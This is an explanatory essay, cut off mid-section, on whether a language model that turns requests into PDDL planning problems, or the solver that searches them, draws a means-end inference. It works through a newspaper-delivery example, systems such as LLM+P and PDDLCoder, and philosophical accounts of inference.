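# Does a language model that writes a solver's input perform means-end inference?

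## How do a language model and a solver divide the work of planning?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a computer can find a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a desired one. Since the early 1970s, researchers have written programs, called planners, that take a problem in a strict formal notation and search for a plan. Planners are fast and their plans come with guarantees, but few people can write the notation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, handle ordinary English well, but for years they planned badly. Around 2023, researchers began to combine the two, using the language model to turn a request into a formal problem and the planner to solve it.

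The arrangement leaves it unclear which part does the practical reasoning. Means-end inference is the step from an end, together with beliefs about what actions bring about, to the actions to take. If a woman wants her bicycle to stop squeaking and reaches for the oil because she believes it will stop the squeak, she has made the whole inference herself. When a language model is joined to a solver, the model reads what the user wants, the solver picks the actions, and the beliefs about what actions do may come from a third party. Whether the model, the solver or the pair together draws the inference affects whether any of them counts as an agent.

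A solver is a program that searches for a solution to a formally stated problem, and a planner is a solver for planning problems. Solver input is the formal text that a solver reads. A language model is a formalizer when it writes solver input and a direct planner when it writes the plan itself.

### A planning problem, worked through

Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, used a small test domain called Delivery, in which a robot takes newspapers from a home base to customers. In a simplified form, the robot stands at the base with two newspapers, and customers A and B want one each. The robot has three actions:

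- **pick-up** requires that the robot is at the home base and that the paper is still there. Afterwards the robot is carrying the paper.
- **move** requires that the robot is at the place it leaves. Afterwards it is at the other place.
- **deliver** requires that the robot is at the customer's place with a paper. Afterwards the customer is satisfied and the robot no longer has that paper.

An action's preconditions are what it requires, and its effects are what it changes. A state is a list of the facts that hold at one moment, and any fact missing from the list counts as false. A goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions are true when the robot reaches that action, and the last state contains all the goal facts.

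The mathematical definition has the same parts. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines a planning problem as ⟨S, s_init, S_G, A, f⟩, where S is the set of possible states, s_init is the starting state, S_G is the set of states that satisfy the goal, A is the set of actions, and f is a function that takes a state and an action and gives the next state. A solution is a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, …, a_N⟩ that leads from s_init to some state in S_G. Most of the systems here deal with classical planning, which assumes that actions always have their stated effects, that nothing else changes the world, and that the planner has the full starting state.

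The standard notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. It splits a problem into two files. The domain file contains what stays the same from one problem to the next, mainly the actions. In the simplified Delivery domain, the entry for deliver could look like this:

```
(:action deliver
  :parameters (?p - paper ?c - loc)
  :precondition (and (carrying ?p) (at ?c))
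  :effect (and (satisfied ?c) (not (carrying ?p))))
```

A description of an action's conditions and effects has the content of what philosophers call an instrumental belief, the belief that a certain action, in certain conditions, brings about a certain result. (Whether a file, or a program that reads it, believes anything is a separate question.) The problem file lists the objects, their initial state and the goal.

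Suppose now that a user types "Take a newspaper to customer A and another to customer B." The end is a state of affairs, two customers with their papers. The model writes its formal statement, the goal:

```
(:goal (and (satisfied a) (satisfied b)))
```

Given the two complete files, the solver returns a plan:

1. (pick-up paper1 home)
2. (pick-up paper2 home)
3. (move home a)
4. (deliver paper1 a)
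5. (move a b)
6. (deliver paper2 b)

The goal does not include picking up or moving. Those actions are in the plan because the robot must have a paper in hand and be at the right location to deliver it, and the solver had to put them in the right order. No shorter plan exists, since delivering to two customers away from the base requires two pick-ups and two moves. The robot could also deliver one paper and come back for the other, which is an equally valid plan with seven actions. Some planners stop at the first valid plan, and others guarantee an optimal one, such as the shortest.

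Even in this toy problem, getting from the goal to a plan takes a lot of work. With two papers and three places, the domain allows 18 specific actions: six pick-ups, six moves between different places and six deliveries. Most of them are impossible at any given moment. There are 18⁶, or about 34 million, sequences of six actions, and eight of them reach the goal. A planner finds one of the eight by systematic search, without trying most of the other sequences.

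### LLM+P

The division of labour goes back to LLM+P. Liu and colleagues were responding to GPT-4's failures when it planned directly. Asked to rearrange five stacked blocks, GPT-4 moved block 3 onto block 5 and two steps later tried to put block 2 there too, although only one block fits. But the model was good at translation, so Liu and colleagues proposed treating PDDL as another language for it to translate into.

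In their system, a human expert first writes one domain file for each domain and supplies one worked example, a simple problem in English paired with its problem file. For each new problem, the model receives this example and the new problem's English description, then writes a problem file. Code passes this file and the domain file to Fast Downward, a widely used planner, which searches for up to 200 seconds. The model then translates the plan into English, or the code sends the actions to a robot.

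GPT-4 needed the example to write a correct file for the blocks problem. Without it, GPT-4 used a term for the empty robot arm that is missing from the domain file and omitted that one block stood on the table. With it, the file was correct, and the planner returned a correct plan of twelve actions. Across seven domains with 20 tasks each, the system solved no tasks without an example. With one, it found the shortest plan for 90% of the block-stacking tasks. When GPT-4 planned directly, it found a correct plan of any length for at most 30% of them.

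Most of the remaining failures came from faulty problem files, and in one domain, where robots paint floor tiles, LLM+P solved no problems. A missing fact about which tiles touch each other is enough to make a problem unsolvable. A planner's guarantees cover only the files it receives. If the model had left customer B out of the Delivery goal, the solver would have returned a three-action plan that was correct for the goal in the file but not for the intended one.

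Liu and colleagues also ran the system on a home robot. The user wanted a mustard bottle moved from the coffee table to the pantry and an empty soup can thrown away. The model wrote a file containing the locations, the distances and an instruction to minimise total cost. The planner's solution was to carry the bottle to the side table, put it down, dispose of the can and then take the bottle to the pantry, at a cost of 22. GPT-4 on its own delivered the bottle first and then went back for the can, at a cost of 31. Neither the user's request nor the model's file included the detour with the bottle.

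The strongest language models can now plan without a solver. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 newly generated planning tasks and no tools. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best classical planner solved 234. GPT-3.5, which dates from the years when the field came to doubt that language models could plan, solved none. Solvers still have advantages, since they run on a single processor core, often within seconds, and some guarantee the shortest plan. But dividing the work between a model and a solver is now a design choice, so we can't assume that the strongest models leave the inference to the solver because they are unable to draw it themselves.

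### How much the model writes

Later systems vary in the share of the formal problem that they leave to the model. Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025), in *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, surveyed about 80 papers and sorted them by whether the model writes goals and problem files, domain files, or both. Other systems have the model write a program instead. Applied to the newspaper robot, the main designs look like this:

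| The model writes | In the Delivery example | Supplied from elsewhere | What outputs the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | The two `satisfied` facts | Domain file, objects, starting state | Solver |
| The problem file | Objects, starting state and goal | Domain file | Solver |
| Both files | Also what pick-up, move and deliver require and change | A description in English | Solver |
| A program that prints the problem file | A loop that prints one `satisfied` fact per customer | Domain file | Solver |
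| A program that returns the plan | A loop that adds a pick-up, a move and a delivery per customer | Domain file, sample problems | The program, when it runs |

The leanest design suits video-game testing, where *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) applies it. Planning experts write one domain file per game, software reads the starting state from the game, and the model only translates a tester's informal wording into a goal. Six models each handled between 92% and 96% of 90 test requests correctly. Half of the requests had no possible translation, for instance because the domain had no term for what the tester wanted, and the most common mistake was to write a goal for one of these anyway.

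Balyo and colleagues at first showed the model the whole problem file, but found that long files lowered its accuracy, so they cut the prompt down to the domain file, a list of objects and the request. The model might have had a general idea of how to reach such a goal, but it no longer had the starting state, on which the actual plan depends.

When the model writes the whole problem file, as in LLM+P, it also has the starting state, and it may get instructions to do more than translate. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) prompts the model to stay faithful to the description and the supplied domain file, but also to aim for a problem that a planner can solve. A problem is solvable if some sequence of actions reaches the goal, so the instruction at least gives the model a reason to think about means.

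Writing the domain file is a larger step. Tantakoun and colleagues judge domains harder to construct than single tasks, and the domain file has a different kind of content, general claims about what actions require and bring about. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024), the model receives plain-language descriptions of the domain and the task and writes both files. The more natural the language, the more it leaves out that a human reader would fill in. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) give the model even less. It gets a short description of the setting, the names of the actions, the objects, the starting state and the goal, and has to supply the preconditions and effects itself. In one of their domains, a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs, and models often produced plans that moved a ring from underneath another. The description didn't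 explicitly forbid this, so the model had to add a rule to the domain file that a human expert would have written in LLM+P.

A language model may be asked to write a program that prints the problem file because the file itself can be very long. The sentence "There are 10,000 blocks, and all the even-numbered ones are in one stack" is short, but the matching PDDL takes tens of thousands of lines. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a short Python program that generates those lines. On large problems in two of the paper's domains, one model used between 1.5 and nearly 4 times as much reasoning text when it had to write the file directly.

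Jiang and colleagues also describe how each job grows. With n objects, the number of possible facts grows as a power of n. The number of possible states is 2 raised to the number of facts, and the number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length. A formalizer handles the facts, while the solver handles the states and sequences. If the model writes a program that prints the problem file, it has even less to write, but the solver's work stays the same.

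The last design has no solver. Silver and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write a Python function that takes any problem in a domain and returns a plan, using "a simple strategy that does not use search". Such a program is a generalized plan. An interpreter, which is software, executes it step by step without itself comparing alternatives.

### Who calls the solver

LLM+P is a fixed pipeline. Code written by people always gets a problem file from the model, runs the planner on it, and returns the result, in that order. Liu and colleagues did not ask the model to recognise when a request calls for planning, and assumed that the robot would know. The model in such a pipeline can write the file without any information that a solver exists, and it would produce the same file if the code then threw the file away.

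Other systems give the model a set of tools and let it decide which to use and when. *MCP-Solver* (Szeider, 2025) connects models this way to solvers for constraints and logical formulas, for problems such as placing queens and knights on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The model builds the solver input piece by piece, chooses when to run the solver and receives the answer. Szeider observed that the model often spotted a wrong solution and then corrected its input.

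PDDLCoder applies the same idea to planning. For up to 50 rounds, the model can create and edit the two files, check their syntax, run Fast Downward, or request a critique of the resulting plan from a second model. The second model sees the plan and the English description but not the files. If the planner finds no plan, the first model gets a report with clues to the cause. If the planner finds a plan that moves a ring from under another, the model can repair the domain file and try again. The solver's plan thus serves as evidence about whether the model stated the problem correctly, which it never does in LLM+P. The final plans worked for 89.6% of 106 test problems. Direct planning reached at most 74.5%, and earlier formalizer designs, which Laule and colleagues adapted to the same test, reached at most 45.3%.

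A model can call a solver without writing its input. *Toward PDDL Planning Copilot* (Benyamin, Mordoch and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot whose users supply finished PDDL files. The model only picks a suitable planner, either one for ordinary problems or one for problems with numerical quantities, and is instructed not to invent any part of a plan. A model can also use a formal tool that isn't a solver. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), the tool only simulates actions. The model chooses one action, sees the result and chooses the next, so the model does the search itself.

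A model that decides to call a planner has arguably taken a small means-end step already, because it needs a plan and running the planner is a way to get one. But that step ends in a tool call. Getting from two waiting customers to "pick up both papers first" is a separate step, and the model's decision to call the planner doesn't establish whether the model or the planner took it.

### Three candidates

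There are three candidates for what draws the inference in that second step. The first is the model, which takes in the end, arranges the problem so that whatever the solver returns will serve that end, and uses the solver much as an engineer uses a calculator. The second is the solver, which takes in a goal and a description of actions and returns a choice of actions. The third is the whole system, made up of the model, the solver and the code that connects them.

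The question is difficult because the ingredients of the inference come from different sources. In the LLM+P version of the newspaper example, the user supplies the end and the model restates it as two facts. A human expert supplies the claims about what picking up, moving and delivering achieve. Only the solver combines the end with these claims, and for the solver the word "satisfied" is an arbitrary label. Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in their tasks with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner. The model works with the meaning of the request, but its assigned task never requires it to consider which paper to pick up or where to go first. The other designs divide the ingredients differently. In PDDLCoder, for example, the model also supplies the claims about actions.

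In practice, the language model may also do part of the solver's job. Many current models write a long passage of reasoning, called a trace, before their answer. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) reports that formalizers routinely use the trace to try out values for the unknowns and rule some out, often until they have the complete answer, and only then write the formal program. In one example, this work filled 45% of the trace, and the program then searched for the answer again.

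## What does it take to draw a means-end inference?

The standard picture of a means-end inference is Aristotle's practical syllogism, a piece of reasoning whose conclusion is an action. In *On the Movement of Animals*, a man needs a covering. A cloak is a covering, so he needs a cloak, and he has to make what he needs. Aristotle counts making the cloak as the conclusion. The man reasons backwards from the cloak to what must come first, and then to what must come before that, until he reaches something he can do right away. The newspaper robot's problem has the same structure, because the robot has to pick something up before it can deliver it.

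Many philosophers now hold that a means-end inference concludes in an intention, rather than in an action as Aristotle held. On their view, someone who decides on Monday to buy a ticket on Friday has finished the inference on Monday. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, gives an example with a necessary means, in which a traveller intends to go to Paris, believes that going there involves buying a ticket, and so forms the intention to buy one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, describe a sufficient means. On their account, a person who desires Q and believes that doing P will bring about Q will, other things being equal, do P.

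Plans involve both necessary and sufficient means. Every plan that satisfies customer A includes a pick-up, so the end and the facts about the actions make that step necessary. No particular plan is necessary, since many different ones work. A means-end inference therefore often ends in a choice among several sufficient means, and its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises the way a theorem follows from axioms.

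Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) revived the subject, warned against reading the syllogism as a record of what goes through someone's head, since people rarely recite premises before they act. She thought it sets out an order that an intentional action has anyway, which the person's answers to "Why are you doing that?" reveal. In a later essay, *Practical Inference*, she also argued that practical reasoning needs no special logic. Suppose the room will cool if the window is open. Someone who learns that the window is open can conclude that the room will cool, and someone who wants a cool room can work back from the same conditional and open the window.

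### What drawing the inference is not

If people can draw such an inference without reciting it, we need a way to distinguish drawing it from stating its premises or carrying out its conclusion. Someone can do either of these without drawing the inference. The expert who writes the Delivery domain file states what picking up, moving and delivering achieve, perhaps long before there are any customers, but concludes nothing about what to do. A courier can follow six numbered instructions without knowing what the trip is for.

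A means-end inference also takes more than an end and a belief that cause the right action. Donald Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope, and who believes that loosening the grip would do it. The thought unnerves the climber so much that the climber's hand loosens. The want and the belief have caused the action that would achieve the end, but the climber hasn't concluded anything from them.

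A person can also work out what would achieve an end without adopting that end. An engineer who calculates that opening a sluice would flood the valley has reasoned about means and formed a belief. *Rational Powers in Action II* describes a classic conception of instrumental rationality, familiar from Kant, whose central principle connects the pursuit of ends to the pursuit of means. On that conception, the calculation becomes part of a means-end inference only if someone who is trying to flood the valley decides to open the sluice. This matters for planning systems because the text of a plan looks the same in both cases.

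### Do the reasons for an end matter?

Planning researchers assume that one person can write down what actions achieve and another can supply the end later. O'Connell (2023), in *Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought*, calls the view behind this the theoretical conception. On this view, whether one action is a means to another doesn't depend on what the agent finds good about the end, so an agent could identify the right means without asking whether the end is worth pursuing. O'Connell rejects this in favour of a practical conception, on which an agent's reasons for acting help determine the content of thoughts about means. Those reasons reveal what the agent takes to be good about the end, and to specify means successfully, an agent must see some final ends as good in themselves.

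Suppose the newspaper robot drops customer A's paper in a puddle outside the door. Whether this is a means of delivering the paper depends on why anyone wanted it delivered. It isn't if the customer wants to read the paper, but it is if the newspaper company only needs to record a delivery. A defender of the theoretical conception can reply that the end was incompletely described. Once the description specifies a dry, readable paper, the facts about how to achieve that end are the same for everyone. The remaining dispute is whether anyone could complete the description without considering the reasons for wanting the paper.

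O'Connell argues for a stronger conclusion in *Against the Possibility of a Merely Instrumentally Rational Agent* (2023): we can't coherently conceive of an agent whose practical rationality consists only in finding means. If so, a component that receives a goal and doesn't assess the goal's worth can't be an agent of that kind. The theoretical conception is a more useful starting point here because it leaves open which component draws the inference, though a candidate that passes every test below could still fail O'Connell's.

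### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Davidson's climber has the premises and performs the action, but lacks the right connection between them. According to Boghossian's taking condition, a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. Boghossian contrasts this with a depressive who, whenever they think "I am having so much fun", goes on to think of the suffering in the world. The link between the two thoughts depends on their contents, but the depressive doesn't treat having fun as a reason to believe that there is suffering.

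Boghossian bases the condition on three features of inference: the thinker makes the premises the basis for believing the conclusion, this basis can be good or bad, and the thinker is responsible for reasoning well or badly. Digestion can also go well or badly, but people don't control it and so aren't directly responsible for it. Boghossian concludes that inference must be a mental action aimed at working out what one has reason to believe. By this standard, machines don't infer, because we hold their designers, builders or users responsible instead. Boghossian mainly discusses inference from belief to belief, but the condition extends easily to the traveller, who would have to take the intention and the belief to support buying a ticket, and form the intention to buy one because of that.

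The main objection is that this requires too much. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, describes a toddler who hears the front door open and calls out "Dada!", and a dog that responds by grabbing a ball to play. Both seem to know who is at the door, and it is hard to see how except by inference, although neither has the concept of one thing supporting another. The same problem arises with choices, since someone can pick chocolate ice cream because they like it without representing the liking as a reason. Smithies also points out that animals and small children act for reasons although we don't hold them responsible for what they do, so a lack of responsibility doesn't show a lack of inference.

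Boghossian replies that a thinker can tacitly take premises to support a conclusion. People learn the steps for unlocking a phone explicitly and later follow them without thinking about them, but the rule still guides them. Children understand "so" early, which suggests that they have a simple notion of support. However, Boghossian is prepared to leave animals out of this account.

Requiring a thinker to believe that the premises support the conclusion also threatens a regress. That belief needs justification, and if the justification comes from another inference, that inference requires another such belief. Boghossian tries to stop the regress with intuitions, which strike the thinker as true and don't need further justification. But the thinker must still apply the intuition to the premises, and that looks like a further inference. Boghossian answers with the example of a tennis player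 who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left, and says that this intention guides the stroke directly, without an inference. Smithies disagrees, arguing that the player intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes left, believes that it is coming left, and so hits a backhand, which looks like a practical inference.

In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) consider whether a weaker condition could replace the taking condition. It would be very odd to infer from a horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that the horoscope is no evidence that you will. The taking condition could explain this, but so could the negative condition that someone drawing an inference must not take the premises to fail to support the conclusion. A toddler with no view about whether the premises support the conclusion meets the negative condition.

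Defenders of the taking condition also disagree about what taking is. Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, describes Tom, who believes that certain spots on a face are a demon's mark and a sign of early death. The spots on Bob's face do indicate a fatal disease, but Tom isn't justified in concluding that Bob will die. To explain this, Valaris needs taking to be something that can be justified or unjustified, like a belief, which rules out intuitions. But Boghossian needs taking to be an intuition to stop the regress. This disagreement makes it doubtful that all inference must meet the condition, though McHugh and Way leave room for a special, reflective kind of inference that does. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, outlines an unreflective kind of taking for humans and other animals.

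### Rules built into the system

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum drop the demand that the thinker have a view about the premises. They call the basic form of inference a bare inferential transition. The step from state A to state B is one if and only if:

1. A and B are discursive, meaning that they have parts in a definite structure, as sentences do and pictures don't;
2. the system has a built-in rule whose "if" part A fits, and whose "then" part B fits, because of the structure of A and B; and
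3. nothing else intervenes to cause the step.

One such rule might take any thought of the form "X is a brown cow" to "X is a cow", and likewise "X is a red car" to "X is a car". The structure it responds to includes logical words such as "if" and "not", but not the meanings of other words. The rule can't be another thought that the system consults, because a version of the earlier regress would then return. It is built in if the system would follow it whenever nothing at a lower level, such as a memory limit or an injury, interfered.

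Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite experiments as evidence that such steps happen without awareness. In one, people saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds, and then p for 50 milliseconds, masked so that they didn't consciously notice it. This made q come to mind more readily. Flashing q did not do the same for p. An association between p and q should have worked in both directions, but the logical rule runs only from p to q.

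One objection is that people infer from the meanings of words. Anyone can conclude that an apple is coloured from the fact that it is red, though no general rule leads from "X is Y" to "X is Z". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that this step is an inference only if the thinker also uses the thought that red things are coloured. Otherwise it is an association, and one can test for that. An association doesn't respond to argument, but it weakens when the two things repeatedly occur apart (extinction) or when one of them acquires an opposite emotional value (counterconditioning).

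Practical inference is a harder case, because Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use the practical syllogism as an example of a rule that is *not* built in. Someone who wants the bicycle quiet and believes that oil will quiet it may still not use the oil, because it would stain the carpet. A competing desire can block the step, whereas only lower-level problems can block a built-in rule. The account could still cover means-end inference if it is applied to the steps before the final choice, such as the step from "the robot can deliver only a paper it is carrying" and "the robot is carrying nothing" to "the robot can't deliver yet". It could also cover a rule whose "if" part already takes competing desires into account.

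### Inference without sentences

Cameron Buckner's *Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds* (2019) is about practical inference and covers animals without language. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager's *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) recounts its central example. Lions don't usually hunt giraffes, whose kick is dangerous, but some lions in the Selous Game Reserve have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. The giraffe looks much the same in either situation, and a lioness judges which one she is in by its similarity to past cases. On Buckner's account, such a judgement is already an inference when it leads to a choice of action. The inference can be a bad one, for example if a storm has left a layer of sand slightly too thin to trap the giraffe's legs, and the lioness can't see the difference and gets kicked.

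Buckner argues that inference is a refined form of association, with no sharp line between them. This is his answer to the objection that the lioness is only associating, since she has come to link riverbeds with easy kills. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) defends a similar position, with a continuum from merely causal steps to conscious inference in language. Where a step falls on it depends on the kind of system, the states it draws on and how it uses the result. This makes the account inclusive but harder to apply, because two people can agree about everything the lioness does and disagree about where she falls on the continuum. The account also fits single choices better than long plans. Recognising that a situation is like an earlier one can be enough for the newspaper robot to pick up a paper now, but a six-step plan needs either a chain of such judgements or a likeness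 between whole problems.

### Procedures that ignore the subject matter

Nicholas Shea's *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* distinguishes two styles of computation, which Millière and Buckner (2026) explain with examples in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. A network that has learned to go from certain patterns of pixels to the label "dog", or from "Curiosity killed the" to "cat", performs a content-specific computation, meaning that whether the step is good depends on what those particular inputs and outputs are about. A non-content-specific computation uses the same procedure whatever the subject. For example, modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if p then q" and p to q, works for both newspapers and giraffes. Unlike a bare inferential transition, a non-content-specific computation doesn't need sentence-like states or a logical rule.

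Because of this breadth, a non-content-specific computation needn't be an inference. A program that sorts any list by length treats all subjects alike without drawing conclusions about them. The distinction is therefore better for identifying one ingredient of reasoning than for defining reasoning. It also faces the difficulty that people often reason better about familiar subjects. They find it easier to check a rule about underage drinkers than a rule of the same logical form about letters and numbers. Shea can accept this, because on his view human conceptual reasoning combines both styles and gains from their different strengths. So dependence on subject matter doesn't rule out a general procedure, though it makes one harder to detect.

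### Tests for a candidate

The accounts share a minimal requirement. If the end changes while the beliefs stay fixed, the action should change to suit the new end, and if an instrumental belief changes, the action should suit the new belief. Davidson's climber fails this. Had the climber believed that *tightening* the grip would get rid of the other man, the nervous hand would have loosened all the same. Beyond that, the accounts call for different tests:

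| Account | What a means-end inference requires | What to look for in a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Taking condition | The candidate takes the end and the instrumental beliefs to support the action, and chooses it for that reason | It drops the action if it stops taking the premises to support it, and we can sensibly hold it responsible for choosing badly |
| Bare inferential transitions | Sentence-like states, and a built-in rule that responds to their structure | The same step occurs for any names in the same structure, and only lower-level trouble, such as a memory limit, blocks it |
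| Lowest bounds | A choice of action by likeness to earlier cases | It responds differently to the same cue in different contexts, and chooses sensibly in new ones |
| Non-content-specific computation | One procedure for any subject matter | The choice keeps its form when the subject changes, and intervening on the candidate's inner workings reveals a shared procedure |

Corrêa and colleagues use random names to test for insensitivity to subject matter. Such a test can show that a general procedure is at work, but it can't show by itself that the states are sentence-like or that the candidate takes one thing to support another.

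### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that language models don't think at all, in which case they can't infer. As Gottlieb and colleagues set it out, the argument has two premises:

- **R1.** If language models think, they are rational.
- **R2.** If language models think, they are not rational.

It follows that they don't think. A thinker is rational, in the sense used here, if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm the belief it ends with. R1 is a generalisation about thinkers, so it allows for the many mistakes people make. Stoljar and Zhang support it with the case of a supposed thinker that never responds correctly to its evidence. They hold that it would be better to conclude that this isn't a thinker than that it is a spectacularly irrational one.

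R2 depends on what a model's evidence is. Stoljar and Zhang argue that if a model has beliefs to reason from, they are about statistical patterns among tokens, the words and pieces of words it processes. A belief that "deliver" often comes after "pick up" is not evidence that a robot must be holding a newspaper to deliver it. The model's conclusions might also be about tokens. Its inferences could then be correct, but they wouldn't be about newspapers.

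Gottlieb and colleagues argue against R1. They claim that irrationality consists in making incorrect inferences, that incorrect inferences are inferences, and that making inferences is thinking, so an irrational system thinks. A mathematics teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's work, for example, doesn't conclude that the student made no inference. The accounts above support the claim that incorrect inferences are inferences, since a rule built into a system can be faulty, and the lioness who gets kicked has still made an inference.

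This doesn't fully answer Stoljar and Zhang, who worried about a system that gets *nothing* right. Some inferences are bad, but it doesn't follow that a system with no good ones is inferring. Still, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account at least allows for a system that makes only bad inferences, so it gives no reason to accept R1.

R2 is the more vulnerable premise. Training a model to predict tokens doesn't limit its internal states to being about tokens. Millière and Buckner describe a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the board position from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to flip one square, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Whether language models have similar states about the wider world is more controversial,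 but if they do, their evidence isn't only about words.

### Do models only associate?

Having rejected the argument from rationality, Gottlieb and colleagues don't conclude that models infer. They argue that if models think, they probably only associate, and they rely on the same contrast as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum:

- **A1.** If a mental transition can be directly changed only by extinction or counterconditioning, and not by rational intervention, it is probably associative.
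- **A2.** The mental transitions of language models can be directly changed only in those ways.

To defend A2, they go through the ways of changing what a model does. They liken further training on text to extinction. A model that has seen only "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will continue "sleep" with "furiously" until enough text with other continuations weakens the link. They liken training on human ratings to counterconditioning, since the model stops writing "that's a stupid question" if raters give it low scores. Developers can also adjust the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is, but this is more like putting electrodes in a brain than changing a particular thought. The only remaining way is to chat with the model.

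The obvious counterexample to Gottlieb and colleagues' view is a chat, where a user can change a model's answer by giving it a reason. They deny that this is rational intervention. They accept that models pick up patterns from a prompt. Given that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9, and they grant that this doesn't look much like associative learning. But they argue that something can be a thinker's reason only if the thinker believes it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these don't change during a chat. So a model can't come to believe what a user tells it, and what the user says can't be the model's reason for anything.

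The step from a model's frozen weights to its having no new beliefs is weak. Gottlieb and colleagues count short-lived judgements as thoughts, alongside lasting beliefs. A person with severe amnesia, who can't form new long-term memories, can still follow an argument and change their mind during a conversation because of something they just heard, even though they won't remember it later. A model's internal activity changes with every message, and Gottlieb and colleagues don't show that this activity can't play the same role.

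If a model has built-in rules, we would also expect its weights to stay frozen during a chat. A person who learns that bananas are really red stops inferring that a banana is yellow because their premises have changed, but they still reason by modus ponens. Likewise, if a model's weights contain the rules and the prompt supplies the premises, a chat should change only the premises. Frozen weights don't prove that a model has such rules, but they aren't evidence against it.

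Gottlieb and colleagues also consider whether a message could work rationally by directing a model's attention. They answer that attention is open to rational assessment only when an inference controls it, so we would first have to know whether the model infers. They conclude that, at best, chatting with models doesn't improve the evidence about what kind of minds they may have. But A2 requires that rational intervention fails to change a model's transitions, and not knowing whether the model infers doesn't establish that.

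### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can look for general procedures directly by altering a network's internal activity and seeing what changes. Gottlieb and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that transformers don't bind variables, meaning they don't keep track of which value goes with which symbol. Millière and Buckner review a later experiment by Wu and colleagues (2025), who trained a transformer on short symbolic programs in which one variable takes its value from another, so that finding a value means following a chain. Early in training, the network relied on shortcuts tied to particular contents. Later it developed a mechanism that passed information along the chain according to the program's structure, whatever the variables and values were. Millière and Buckner call this a clear case of non-content-specific computation. They leave open whether it is a bare inferential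 transition, which would also require sentence-like states and a rule as robust as a built-in one should be.

That network was trained for one formal task, and the evidence for models trained on ordinary text is more mixed. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that such models can form a circuit, or part of the network, that handles syllogisms in general, but that knowledge stored elsewhere can override it when a valid conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. People make similar errors. This is compatible with Shea's view, on which the two styles of computation can interfere with each other. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, whether the model draws inferences depends largely on whether the override is a performance error, in which another system interrupts the rule, or a sign that no such rule is built in.

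On means-end inference, Millière and Buckner found no evidence that the Othello network plays out future moves to find a way to win. Its representation of the board could guide each move without planning. But they cite Jenner and colleagues (2024), who studied a chess-trained transformer that appears to look several moves ahead. A model's written reasoning is less reliable evidence. The steps can be invalid even when the answer is right, and some models have performed better after training on nonsensical traces. So a trace with well-ordered ends and means may not show how the model reached its plan.

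Under Shea's distinction, a language model could draw means-end inferences, and the experimental support for this is stronger than under the other accounts. Buckner's account also allows it, provided that the model's choices come from procedures that carry over to new cases and not from memorised responses. Under Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, the question can't be settled until researchers know more about the form of a model's internal states. All three accounts address what a model could do, and a model that can draw a means-end inference may still write a problem file without drawing one.

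The taking condition, as Boghossian applies it, rules out the model. It rules out the solver on the same ground, since nobody holds a planner responsible for its plans, and combining the two machines doesn't satisfy the condition either. If machines can't infer, then nobody inferred the home robot's detour with the mustard bottle, since no person had worked it out.

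## Does the solver draw the inference?

In the newspaper example, only the solver starts with a goal and ends with actions, so the simplest answer is that the solver draws the inference. Judging that answer requires examining what a planner does between reading its two files and printing a plan.

### The first steps of a search

Many planners use heuristic forward search. They start from the initial state, generate the states that the possible actions would lead to, and use a heuristic, or rough estimate of the distance to the goal, to choose where to continue. One example is FF, which beat every other fully automatic planner at a competition in 2000. Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, define an action *o* by three lists: its preconditions pre(*o*), the facts it adds, add(*o*), and the facts it deletes, del(*o*). If a state S contains all the preconditions, the next state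 is

Result(S, *o*) = (S ∪ add(*o*)) \ del(*o*),

which is the old state with the added facts put in and the deleted facts taken out.

At the start of the Delivery problem, only four of the 18 actions are possible. The robot can pick up either paper or move to either customer. Calculating the exact distance to the goal from each resulting state would take too long, so FF solves an easier, "relaxed" problem in which actions never delete anything. In the relaxed problem, a robot that moves from the home base to A is then in both places, and a robot that delivers a paper still has it.

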